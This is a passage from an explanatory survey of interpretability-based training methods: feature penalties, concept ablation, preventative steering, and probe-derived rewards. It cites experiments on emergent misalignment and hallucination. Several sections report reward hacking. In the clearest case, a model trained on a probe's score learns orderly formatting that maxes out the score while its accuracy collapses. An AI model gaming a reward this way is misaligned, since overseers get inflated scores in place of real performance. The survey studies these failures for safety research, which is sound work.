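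Projection leaves the examples and the loss unchanged. Each new pirate sentence is still unlikely under the current model, so it produces another gradient towards pirate speech, and each time the developer has to block every way the model could learn it.

### A loss against unwanted language switching

The most thoroughly tested penalty of this kind is the one in *Qwen-Scope* against slipping into the wrong language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe it fully in *SASFT*. They looked for features specific to one language by subtracting each feature's average strength on text in other languages from its average on text in that language. The Chinese feature's value rose over the tokens before a model slipped into Chinese. Subtracting that feature's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting an English feature's direction had little effect. This is good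 evidence that the Chinese feature helps cause the switch.

The subtraction had to be large to work, and large changes can damage other abilities. So instead of repeating it every time the model ran, they trained the model to keep the value down by itself, using the penalty max(0, f(h) − m) described earlier. Unlike the gradient of a probe's score, the penalty's gradient has a constant size while f(h) is above m, however active the feature is. Below m it is zero, so the penalty doesn't push the feature below its normal level. They didn't apply the penalty to Chinese text, where the Chinese feature should be active.

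The choice of threshold, m, affected how well the penalty worked. An encoder value can be negative, and a Chinese feature might average −3 on English text. If it rises to −0.5, a threshold of zero gives no penalty, while a threshold of −3 gives a penalty of 2.5. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, ordinary fine-tuning produced stray Russian in 0.57% of answers. The penalty reduced this to 0.22% when the threshold was the feature's average, but raised it to 0.90% when the threshold was zero.

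Deng and colleagues fine-tuned five models to test switching into Chinese, Russian and Korean, with two sizes of dataset for each language. They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and two alternatives that need no interpretability. One added reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in the right language. The other penalised the model for giving a high probability to tokens of the unwanted language. These are the percentages of answers with stray Chinese after training on the larger dataset:

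| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With language reward | With token penalty | With feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The feature penalty cut switching by more than half in 23 of the 30 combinations of model, language and dataset, and did better than both alternatives in 28. Switching was rare to begin with, so the absolute gains are small. For Qwen3-8B and Chinese, the feature penalty was barely better than the token penalty. Penalising features in several layers worked better than penalising them in one, as one would expect if later layers can bring the concept back.

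The side effects were modest, with some scores falling and others rising. Qwen3-8B lost 2.1 points on a general knowledge test and 2.9 on a common-sense reasoning test, but gained 2.4 in programming. With the token penalty, the same model lost 8 points in common-sense reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.1 points in general knowledge and 4.1 in programming.

Deng and colleagues counted stray characters in the answers, so their measure of success doesn't depend on the SAE. But *Qwen-Scope* reports no test of the features after training, so it is unknown whether the Chinese feature is still active whenever the trained model writes Chinese.

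The Qwen Team decided against using the same penalty for endless repetition. The features active when a model got stuck in a loop were also active when it repeated a question on request or copied the options in a multiple-choice test. Suppressing them would probably have damaged useful repetition too.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, including Nanda, introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. CAFT removes a concept from the activations themselves while the model trains. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the steps:

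1. Fine-tune the model normally, and record how its activations differ from those of the original model.
2. Find the main directions of difference, either with an SAE or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the differences vary most.
3. Have a person or a language model read the passages that score highest on each direction, and choose the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
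4. Return to the original model and fine-tune it again, removing those directions at every step.
5. Stop removing them once training is over.

If the columns of Q are the chosen directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the removal replaces h with

h − QQᵀh.

If the single direction is (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the part of h along that direction has length 2, so removing it leaves (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

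CAFT removes the same directions as gradient projection from the gradient that reaches the earlier layers, but it also changes what the later layers receive. With gradient projection, the later layers can learn to respond more strongly to any pirate signal already in the activation. CAFT removes that signal throughout training, so they have to learn the task without it, though they could still rebuild the concept from other directions.

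Riché and colleagues tested CAFT and several other methods in nine set-ups, using models from five families. In each set-up, the training data showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. One used reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad advice becomes harmful on unrelated subjects. Measuring both traits is important because a method that stopped the model from learning anything would also remove all the misalignment.

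On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than preventative steering (described below) or inoculation prompting. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting in three set-ups where the unwanted trait, such as writing in an unfamiliar cipher, was hard to produce with a prompt. The confidence intervals were wide, and Riché and colleagues were promoting their own method. They also changed CAFT by taking its directions from a model trained on separate examples of the unwanted trait instead of one trained on the task. They argue that this isolates the trait better, but the result may not hold for the original version.

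The comparison covers the models' behaviour and the coherence of their answers, but it doesn't test whether the removed directions still represent the same concept in the trained model. This question arises for CAFT because the directions return once training ends, after the later layers have learned to work without them.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait during training, which is the opposite of what CAFT does. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed it in the same 2025 paper as the persona vectors described earlier. While fine-tuning the model on the problematic data, the developer adds a multiple of a persona vector, such as the one for flattery, to the activations at one layer on every token. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

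Suppose the training answers have a flattery level of 3, the model's own level is 1, and the loss is (3 − total)², where the total is the model's own level plus whatever steering adds. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's own level to 3. If steering adds 2 during training, the loss is already zero, so the weights don't change, and the total returns to 1 when the steering stops. If steering adds only 1, training raises the model's own level to 2. If steering adds 5, the total starts at 6, so training lowers the model's own level by 3, to −2, which makes the model less flattering than it was at the start. The result therefore depends on the steering strength, which the developer has to find by trial.

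Riché and colleagues found that preventative steering worked better at a strength of 5 than at 1. At 5, it was among the best of the existing methods they compared, and it worked in two of the three set-ups with hard-to-prompt traits. For four of the nine set-ups, they report the best of three vectors, which somewhat overstates how well the method works.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked at what else the method changes. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, at strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, the trained models showed the trait in 89% to 100% of cases. The table gives the trait at strength 3, and the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a safety test, without steering and at strength 3:

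| Model and trait | Trait at strength 3 (%) | Harmful requests, no steering (%) | Harmful requests, strength 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

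Steering against hallucination changed the models' refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where the models still hallucinated in more than 96% of cases. Training on the hallucination data had apparently made the models less likely to refuse, and steering may have counteracted that. General knowledge varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and coherence held steady. The side effect was welcome here, but a developer who had checked only hallucination and general ability would have missed it.

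Other safety tests gave different results from HarmBench. In the sycophancy experiment with Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench showed no change, but compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

Tang and colleagues also steered against the traits in the original models, without fine-tuning, and brought both traits below 6%. But those models had never learned the traits from the data, so the two results aren't comparable. The researchers also didn't test whether the persona vectors, extracted from the original models, still measured sycophancy or hallucination correctly in the fine-tuned models.

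### An easy alternative solution

Nanda explains when such methods should work by arguing that gradient descent usually finds the easiest way to fit the training data. If a model can fit the data only by getting round an intervention, the intervention has to withstand the full pressure of training. If the model can fit the data in another way, the intervention only has to be harder to get round than the other way is to learn. Nanda therefore expects these methods to be most useful for choosing between two ways of generalising from the same data, such as giving bad advice on one subject or becoming harmful in general. On the evidence, he says only that CAFT "seems to somewhat work".

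Goodfire calls its version of the principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradient. It lists CAFT and preventative steering among its inspirations. On The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam said that preventative steering works because it changes the loss landscape, meaning how the loss varies with the weights. In the flattery example, learning to flatter no longer lowers the loss, so training doesn't push the model toward it.

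The language-switching results fit this argument well. The training answers are meant to be in the right language, so a model that stays in that language lowers both the task loss and the penalty. This also makes language switching an easy test, and it provides no evidence that the penalty would still work if the training data contained stray Chinese.

The argument also predicts that preventative steering should do better than CAFT when the data contain the unwanted trait, because steering reduces the pressure to learn the trait, whereas CAFT only removes one route to it. Riché and colleagues' averages suggest that steering does do better. They also found that using a small set of added weights, instead of a vector, to supply the trait lowered the loss at the start of training in most set-ups, as this explanation requires. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, however, most models kept much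 of the trait. This may be because a fixed vector adds the same amount to every token, whereas the trait appears unevenly in real answers. The model's weights would then learn whatever the vector didn't supply.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice and tried to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising changes in 20 SAE features. They chose features that changed during ordinary fine-tuning, could make the original model misaligned when steered one way, and could repair the misaligned model when steered the other way. The penalty compares each feature with its value in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text, and grows with the square of any change in the harmful direction.

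After one pass through the data, the ordinarily fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated test questions. The penalty cut this to 21% at a moderate strength and to 2.8% at a very high one, though 12% of answers at the higher strength were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one brought misalignment to 3% with almost no added incoherence. The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad advice. Across six subjects, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, while the models still gave the bad advice they were trained to give almost as often as before. Penalising random features had little or no effect. In the researchers' own comparison, their method gave a better trade-off than preventative steering.

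When they trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so the model didn't need those layers to get round the penalty. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's removed the misalignment, which means the harmful signal was already there. A new search at the same layer found other features that could control misalignment, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. This closely resembles the example in which an insult moved from the first number to the second.

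Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked the SAE afterwards, and it still reconstructed the model's activations well. This check is only partial, because good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features. They didn't retest the 20 features as detectors of misalignment. A developer who relied on those features could have concluded that the model was safe.

The model did have an easy alternative in this experiment, which was to give bad advice about finance and behave well elsewhere, and it mostly did this for one pass through the data. Nanda's argument could still explain the later failure if the alternative was slightly harder to learn and longer training was enough for the model to get around the intervention on 20 features. But the argument could explain almost any result this way, because nobody had measured beforehand how hard either route was to learn. A better test would keep the intervention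 the same and vary the alternative, for example by mixing different shares of plain arithmetic into the pirate text. If the argument is right, the intervention should last longer as the share of plain arithmetic rises.

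## Using a probe's score as a reward

Reinforcement learning can use a probe's score as a reward without differentiating through the probe, which a loss term can't avoid. How well using a reward protects the probe depends on which model's activations the probe reads and which part of the gradient the developer computes.

### Two ways to raise the expected reward

Suppose a probe reads a model's own activations on an answer y and returns a reward R(y, θ), where θ stands for the model's weights. The expected reward is

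J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y, θ),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = Σ R(y, θ) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇R(y, θ).

Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), both sums are averages over the model's own answers:

∇J = E[ R(y, θ) ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇R(y, θ) ].

The first term makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second changes the activations so that the probe gives the same answers higher scores. For a plain probe with score p, ∇R is p(1 − p) times w·(∂h/∂θ). This is the negative of the gradient of the loss penalty described earlier.

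Suppose a model writes answers A and B equally often, and the probe scores them 0.8 and 0.3. One weight raises the log-odds of writing A. Another moves the activations along the probe's direction w for both answers and has no effect on the text. The expected reward rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.125 per unit of the first weight, and by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.185 per unit of the second. An optimiser that followed the full gradient would therefore change the second weight more, and part of the increase in reward would come without any change in the answers.

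Standard policy-gradient training, the usual way to do reinforcement learning on language models, omits the second term. It treats each reward as a fixed number attached to a sampled answer, so it would not change the second weight in the example. But the reward still depends on the weights, because updates that change the answers also change the activations, and the same answer may get a different score later. If the activations drift so that the probe scores some kind of answer too highly, the first term will make that kind of answer more common.

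With a frozen copy, R depends only on y, so the second term is zero and the same text always gets the same score.

### The pressure that remains

Even with a frozen copy, a model can raise its reward by writing text that the probe misjudges. Training also favours answers that score highly only because the probe is wrong about them. If these errors share a pattern, the model can learn it without any information about the probe. This can happen even if the probe was highly accurate before training. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) describes a probe that identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly, but adding it to the reward made performance collapse.

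Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model doesn't guarantee that it will work on the trained model. The reward doesn't push the trained model's activations in a direction that would mislead the probe, but they can still change during training, so the probe may need retraining.

### Four probes trained on Gemini's judgements

The fullest test of a probe reward is the hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues, who call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. Before this training, the model answered about 21,000 questions four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, listed the checkable claims in the answers and checked each one twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Of about 5 million claims, Gemini judged 65% supported and 23% unsupported.

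Gemma then reviewed the unsupported claims, using a prompt that presented the answer as a student's and the claim as flagged by a grader. It had to maintain, retract or correct the claim and write a short continuation of the answer. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error without adding another, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing.

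The researchers used these labels to train four probes on the original Gemma's activations:

- The localisation probe finds where each claim begins and ends, by predicting whether a token belongs to the same claim as the one before it.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the claim without a new error.
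- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the specific error.

On answers not used to train the probes, the classification probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, and the other three each reached 0.88. The first two probes form the monitor, and the last two supply the reward.

### From a probe score to a reward

At each training step, the model answers a batch of questions and the monitor flags claims with a score of at least 0.7. The model then writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the update makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely. Training therefore rewards only corrections and retractions, not the factual accuracy of the original answers.

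The probe score is only part of the reward. The frozen Gemma also reads each response as a judge and checks whether it is legible, specific and consistent with the action the model chose. The rules are:

| Response to a flagged claim | Reward |
|---|---|
| Illegible, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Too vague, or mentions the "student" or "grader" | 0 |
| Maintains the claim, or doesn't match the chosen action | 0 |
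| Correction | The correction probe's score, limited to 0.1–0.95, or to at most 0.65 if it fails a stricter test of specificity |
| Retraction | The retraction probe's score minus λ, limited to 0.1–0.95, then multiplied by 0.65 |

The number λ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the valid responses and falls when they make up less. Without it, the model could earn most of its reward by retracting, which is easier than finding the right fact. A KL penalty also discourages drift from a reference model, but after 192 of the 360 steps the researchers replaced that reference with the partly trained model, so the penalty no longer measured distance from the original Gemma.

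Under these rules, a retraction can earn at most 0.95 × 0.65, or about 0.62. In one test example, the correction probe gave a score of 0.785 to a correction that Gemini judged a failure. If such a correction passed the judges during training, it would earn more than a perfect retraction.

The results seem to show the effect of λ. Before training, Gemma correctly retracted 13% of the hallucinations that the monitor caught and fixed 4%. After 60 steps it retracted 50% and fixed less than 3%. By step 96 it retracted 21% and fixed 10%, presumably because λ had made retractions less rewarding, and by step 360 it retracted 36% and fixed 17%. The combined share of retractions and fixes was therefore about as high after 60 steps as at the end. The added rules probably contributed as much to the increase in corrections as the probes did.

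Maintaining a claim always earned zero, even if the claim was true and the monitor had flagged it by mistake, and this led the model to give up true claims. The original Gemma maintained 29% to 44% of such claims, depending on the random seed, but the trained model maintained almost none. The trained model also sometimes retracted too much. For example, after inventing details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real and important US Supreme Court case on taxation, it withdrew them by suggesting that the case didn't exist.

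### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues tested the model on 999 new questions. As the model wrote each answer, the monitor flagged claims, and the model generated 32 possible responses to each flagged claim. The system identified the most common action among the 32, used the reward probe to choose the best response that took that action, and inserted it after the claim. The model then continued its answer. In one answer, the model stated that the European Commission had blocked a Siemens takeover of Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. It then added that it wasn't aware of a blocked takeover in that year and advised the reader to check. The Commission blocked the deal in 2019, so Gemini counted this as a correct retraction, although the false date remained in the answer.

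The overall reduction in hallucinations was 58%. The number of unsupported claims per answer, calculated from the full results and averaged over three seeds, shows where it came from:

| Stage | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without monitoring | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| With responses inserted in the text | 13.0 | 9.6 |
| After counting successful and harmful responses | 12.0 | 7.4 |
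| Reduction from 17.5 | 31% | 58% |

The change in the model itself accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points, because the trained model wrote 15.8 unsupported claims per answer without any help. Training never directly rewarded this reduction, so practice at correcting claims must have carried over to ordinary writing. Another 35 points came from placing corrections and retractions in the context, which led the model to write fewer unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. The remaining 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves, which fixed or removed about 3.1 unsupported claims per answer but wrongly changed about 0.9 true ones, for a net gain of 2.2.

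Monitoring the original model, with no reinforcement learning, reduced hallucinations by 31%. Training added about 27 points, bringing the reduction to 58%. Choosing the best of 32 responses contributed little to this gain, since the trained model with the monitor reached about 57% with a single response. Without the monitor, the trained model achieved only the 10% reduction. As Prasad and colleagues acknowledge, the claim that RLFR makes Gemma 58% less likely to hallucinate is about the whole system.

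Little of the improvement came from writing less. Without inserted text, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. With inserted responses, it made 59.1, but the share of claims that were unsupported still fell from about 28% to 16%. Gemini compared complete answers from the two models, without inserted text, and preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time, so overall quality seems to have stayed the same.

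Inserting responses caused a new fault in about 3% of answers. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a minor error and later wrote that it wasn't familiar with the case at all. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

A more general weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results. If Gemini consistently accepted a certain kind of false correction, the probes would learn to reward it and Gemini would then grade it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, using their own web searches, but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini.

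### What the comparisons establish

Prasad and colleagues tested whether the probes provide information that Gemma can't give in words. They had the original Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim, then used either the reward probes or Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10 to choose among them. About 34% of the caught hallucinations were fixed or correctly retracted when the probes chose, compared with 22% when Gemma did. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers had used Gemma's grades as the reward, and training made the model hallucinate more. Gemma's activations therefore seem to contain information about its errors that it can't express in its grades.

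The comparison is less informative about probes as a type of reward model, because the probes learned from hundreds of thousands of Gemini's judgements and Gemma's written grades had no such training. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on the correction data, but it raised the share of fixed claims by only 2 to 4 points, and they didn't pursue it at a larger scale. They also didn't compare the probes with an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels, which might do as well and would also be far cheaper to run than Gemini.

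The missing comparison also limits how much the experiment supports interpretability in particular. Prasad and colleagues argue that small probes on existing features should need less data than an ordinary reward model and leave fewer ways to exploit them. This is plausible, but their results don't test it. The retraction and correction probes are also more elaborate than a plain probe.

### The probes on the trained model

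At test time, the monitor read the trained model's own activations. With responses inserted in the text, it had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. Of every 100 hallucinations the model still wrote, the monitor missed 44. Of the 56 it caught, the model fixed 12, correctly retracted 20 and handled 24 badly.

Without inserted responses, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61. The full results imply that recall for the original model was about 0.62 with or without them. Training barely changed recall on ordinary answers but lowered it by about six points when the model could read its own corrections. The probe may have become less accurate on the changed activations, or the remaining hallucinations may have been harder to detect. These figures can't show which explanation is right because the two models wrote different text.

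Training had put more direct pressure on the reward probes, so Prasad and colleagues tested them separately. They had the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose among them. The probes read the frozen Gemma's activations on the responses in one condition and the trained model's in the other. About 55% of hallucinations were fixed or correctly retracted in both conditions. They describe this as a test with a single seed, but their full results list three, all with nearly the same outcome.

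This is good evidence that the probes can still rank the trained model's responses to a given claim. It doesn't show whether their scores still correspond to the right probabilities, or how well they would detect errors in other kinds of text. A developer who wanted to use a score of 0.8 as a cut-off would need new labelled examples.

Prasad and colleagues showed that better corrections were easier to learn than text that fooled the frozen probes, at least for 360 steps and by Gemini's judgement. In announcing the work, they conclude that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't show this, because the reward came from a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could gain nothing by changing its own activations unless its text also changed. A fair comparison would need a second training run with the probes on the model in training, which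 they don't report.

### Costs and other abilities

Probe rewards are attractive mainly because they are cheap to compute. Prasad and colleagues needed rewards for 32,768 responses at each training step. They estimate that computing these with Gemini for the first 300 steps would have cost at least $344,064, at $35 per thousand web searches. Their own system cost $3,818, about 90 times less.

The estimate leaves out the cost of the probes' training labels. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. If each batch and each grade were priced as one search, the labels would have cost about $58,000, which would reduce the saving on a first training run to between five- and sixfold. The saving would approach 90-fold only if a developer could reuse the probes for many runs.

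The trained model's scores on ten standard tests were mostly unchanged. Nine moved by a point or less, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. But some of the tests may not have worked properly. In this set-up, the original Gemma scored 23.3 on MATH and 72.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Google reports 83.8 and 94.4. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting and answer extraction may be responsible. If the software failed to recognise most of the correct answers, a loss of ability might not have shown up in the scores.

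All this evidence comes from the company that developed the method, and it covers only one model and one type of question. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath agreed that their techniques are immature and that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet.

Probe rewards are also less useful when a program can easily check the output. The online post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* concerns models that earn rewards by cheating in ways visible in the output. The cheats that emerged in training were mostly obvious, so a probe added little to an ordinary check. The subtler cheats that a probe might have caught almost never appeared.

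### Rewards built from SAE features

A reward can also come from SAE features, which need labels only when someone chooses which features to reward. *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl*, another online post, describes a reward that combined the correctness of the final answer with SAE feature readings on every token. Qwen3.5-4B's score on GSM8K rose from 64% to 83%, though some of that gain presumably came from rewarding correct answers. A version that used the same features to score whole answers reached 76%, and the 7-point difference suggests that token-level feedback helped. The result also depended on the training settings, since the first 232 steps, at a lower learning rate, brought no improvement.

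Preference data offers a way to learn which features to reward. A conventional reward model calculates its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last activation, and those numbers have no individual meaning that a developer can inspect. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, replaced them with SAE features. They took the activation of an answer's last token halfway through a Llama model, passed it through an SAE's encoder and discarded the later layers. The reward is

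r = Σ wₖzₖ,

where zₖ is the strength of feature k and wₖ is its learned weight. They trained the weights on about 80,000 preference pairs, using the same kind of loss as DPO but with the rewards in place of the log-ratios.

The reward is a sum, so each feature contributes exactly wₖzₖ, without the approximation error of gradient attribution. The weight was negative for a feature labelled "harmful actions and advice" and positive for one labelled "ethical considerations". A developer can also change a weight by hand. When Zhang and colleagues did this for one safety-related feature, rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other answers.

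The best version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models identify the better answer. The best conventional model in the comparison scored 72.5. Replacing the trained SAE encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features helped.

The feature labels can be wrong even if the sum is exact. For example, the "ethical considerations" feature activated on the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A model trained on this reward might learn to add polite endings, especially because the reward model reads only the last token's activation. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model on existing answers and didn't train a language model with it.

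The features may also not have kept their meaning. The researchers froze the SAE but continued to train the layers that supply its input, so the encoder received different activations from those it was trained on. They labelled the features after this training, which avoids relying on outdated labels, but they don't report whether the SAE could still reconstruct the new activations.

### Using steering to create bad examples

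A developer can also use features in reinforcement learning without using them to score outputs. *Qwen-Scope* does this with the steered examples of endless repetition mentioned earlier.

The team looked for features that were much stronger at a repeated token's last occurrence than at its first. Comparing the same token avoided picking up features that only represent the word. Suppressing the features they found made repetition less common in answers prone to it, and strengthening them caused repetition in normal answers, so these features helped cause the repetition.

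For each prompt, the model wrote a group of answers, and the team steered it towards repetition on just one of them. An ordinary reward model then scored the whole group. Suppose three normal answers each score 1 and the repetitive one scores 0. The average is 0.75, so the normal answers are 0.25 above it and the repetitive answer is 0.75 below, and the update makes repetition less likely. Without the steered answer, all the rewards in this example would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group.

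This probably works because even the unsteered model gives further repetition a high probability once a text has begun to repeat itself. Training on the steered answer can lower that probability, even though the unsteered model would rarely have written that answer.

In tests on about 10,000 separate prompts, repetition quickly fell to a very low level in all three Qwen3 models, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. Scores on a multilingual mathematics test were 1.4 to 5.9 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the two larger models scored 1.0 and 1.5 points lower on a test of following instructions.

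The team had first tried steering the model towards better answers, but steering couldn't supply the exact steps that a reasoning problem requires. It also sometimes made the text less fluent, and the model might have learned to imitate that text. Poor fluency matters much less in an answer that the model learns to avoid. The method also puts less pressure on the features than a probe reward does, because the model isn't rewarded for changing the features' readings.

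## When a higher probe score does not mean better behaviour

A probe learns whatever separates the positive and negative examples in its training data, and style often separates them well. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) gives an example from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and negation, predict which answers are true with an AUROC of 0.715. Negation helps most, presumably because a true answer about a myth often denies it. A probe trained on these labels could therefore score well above chance without detecting truth.

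A probe's training labels can also describe something other than the property the probe is named after. Researchers often train lie-detection probes by telling a model to be honest in some conversations and deceptive in others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that such probes could still distinguish the two instructions when the response contained nothing that could be a lie, and that they didn't consistently score the model's actual lies higher than its honest answers.

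Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are correct, and a neat layout appears in 80% of the correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones. A probe that responds only to layout has an AUROC of 0.80. It is useful for choosing solutions, since 56 of every 100 are neat and 48 of those 56 (86%) are correct. If a developer instead rewards the model for a high score, the model can learn to lay out every solution neatly. Every solution then gets the top score, but still only 60% are correct, or fewer if the model's arithmetic gets worse during training. Length and format can distort a probe's scores in the same way.

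### One probe as a selector and as a reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy tried both uses with a single probe in a project for a Stanford course in June 2026. Their half-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, played Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program can check every solution, so the researchers could compare the probe's score with whether the solution was correct.

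They first trained the model for 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, with the program's verdict as the reward. They then fitted a plain probe to the activations at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out problems.

The probe worked very well as a selector. When the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the probe chose one, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. When the system answered only if the probe's score was high enough, which was about half the time, 98% of its answers were correct. With a model three times larger, the gain from choosing among 16 solutions was 8.6 points.

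The researchers then made the probe's score the only reward and trained for another 100 steps, starting once from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and once from the earlier, fine-tuned model. The probe read a copy of the model that they refreshed each round, and no gradient passed through it.

| Measure | From the model after reinforcement learning | From the earlier model |
|---|---|---|
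| Probe's score | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.47 → 0.99 |
| Program's score during training | 0.57 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.17 |
| First answers correct in a separate test (%) | 55.0 → 23.6 | 29.0 → 7.3 |

Yeung and Ramaswamy summarise the losses as 25 and 22 points, but these figures come from different measures. The losses were 25 and 13 points during training, and 31 and 22 in the separate test. For the earlier model, even 22 points understates the damage, because training for the same number of steps with the program's verdict as the reward had raised its accuracy to 55%.

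In the first run, the program's score stayed between 0.52 and 0.59 for about 40 steps while the probe's score climbed. By step 60 the probe's score was 0.95 and the program's was 0.39. In the second run, accuracy fell from the start.

### What the score was measuring

To find out what the model had learned, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven signs of orderly reasoning in its solutions, such as numbered steps and the word "therefore". After ordinary reinforcement learning, the average solution had 2.0 of these signs, and solutions with more of them were more often correct (correlation 0.32). After the second run with the probe as reward, the average was 4.3, and every solution, right or wrong, had at least three. In one solution, the model wrote that it would work step by step, then gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84, when the target was 25.

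Style is therefore a likely explanation for the high scores, though the evidence is incomplete. The correlation between the marks and correctness fell to 0.03, but it was almost certain to fall once nearly every solution had the marks and few were correct. A more direct test would be to add the marks to wrong solutions and check whether the probe's score rises. The researchers suggest training a probe on solutions rewritten in a neutral style, but they haven't tried it.

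The model also ended the two runs with different habits, writing many answers to each problem in the first and only one in the second. Both runs reached a score of 0.99, so the probe probably had more than one weakness, and a developer who fixed one might leave the other in place.

### Steering before and after training

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the probe's direction had a causal effect on accuracy. They pushed the activations along it at the end of the reasoning, let the model finish, and compared the results with an equally strong push in a random direction. Before the probe became the reward, it could predict correctness, but pushing along its direction didn't reliably improve accuracy over the random push. At three strengths, the difference ranged from 7 points worse to 2 points better.

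They repeated the test on the model from the first run, and the differences were now +4, +8 and −5 points. A second direction, which also predicted correctness but was not used in the reward, differed from random by at most 2 points. They conclude that training had given the model a partial causal link along the rewarded direction.

This is weak evidence. It comes from about 100 partly written solutions, and the 8-point gap is the best result from three strengths. At that strength, pushing along the probe's direction raised accuracy only from 23.7% to 25.3%. Most of the gap arose because the random push lowered accuracy to 17.0%. In the earlier test, one random push had raised accuracy by 6 points.

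### Limiting the probe's influence

The collapse didn't occur when the program's verdict stayed in the reward. In one design, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the verdict by the probe's score. The program gave 1 to a correct answer and 0.1 to a readable but wrong one, so no wrong answer could earn more than 0.1. The model got 61.1% of its first answers right, compared with 58.3% after ordinary training. In another design, the model wrote eight solutions and only the four with the highest probe scores affected the weights. Accuracy was 59.8%, and the average number of answers per solution halved to 0.91, so some solutions contained no answer.

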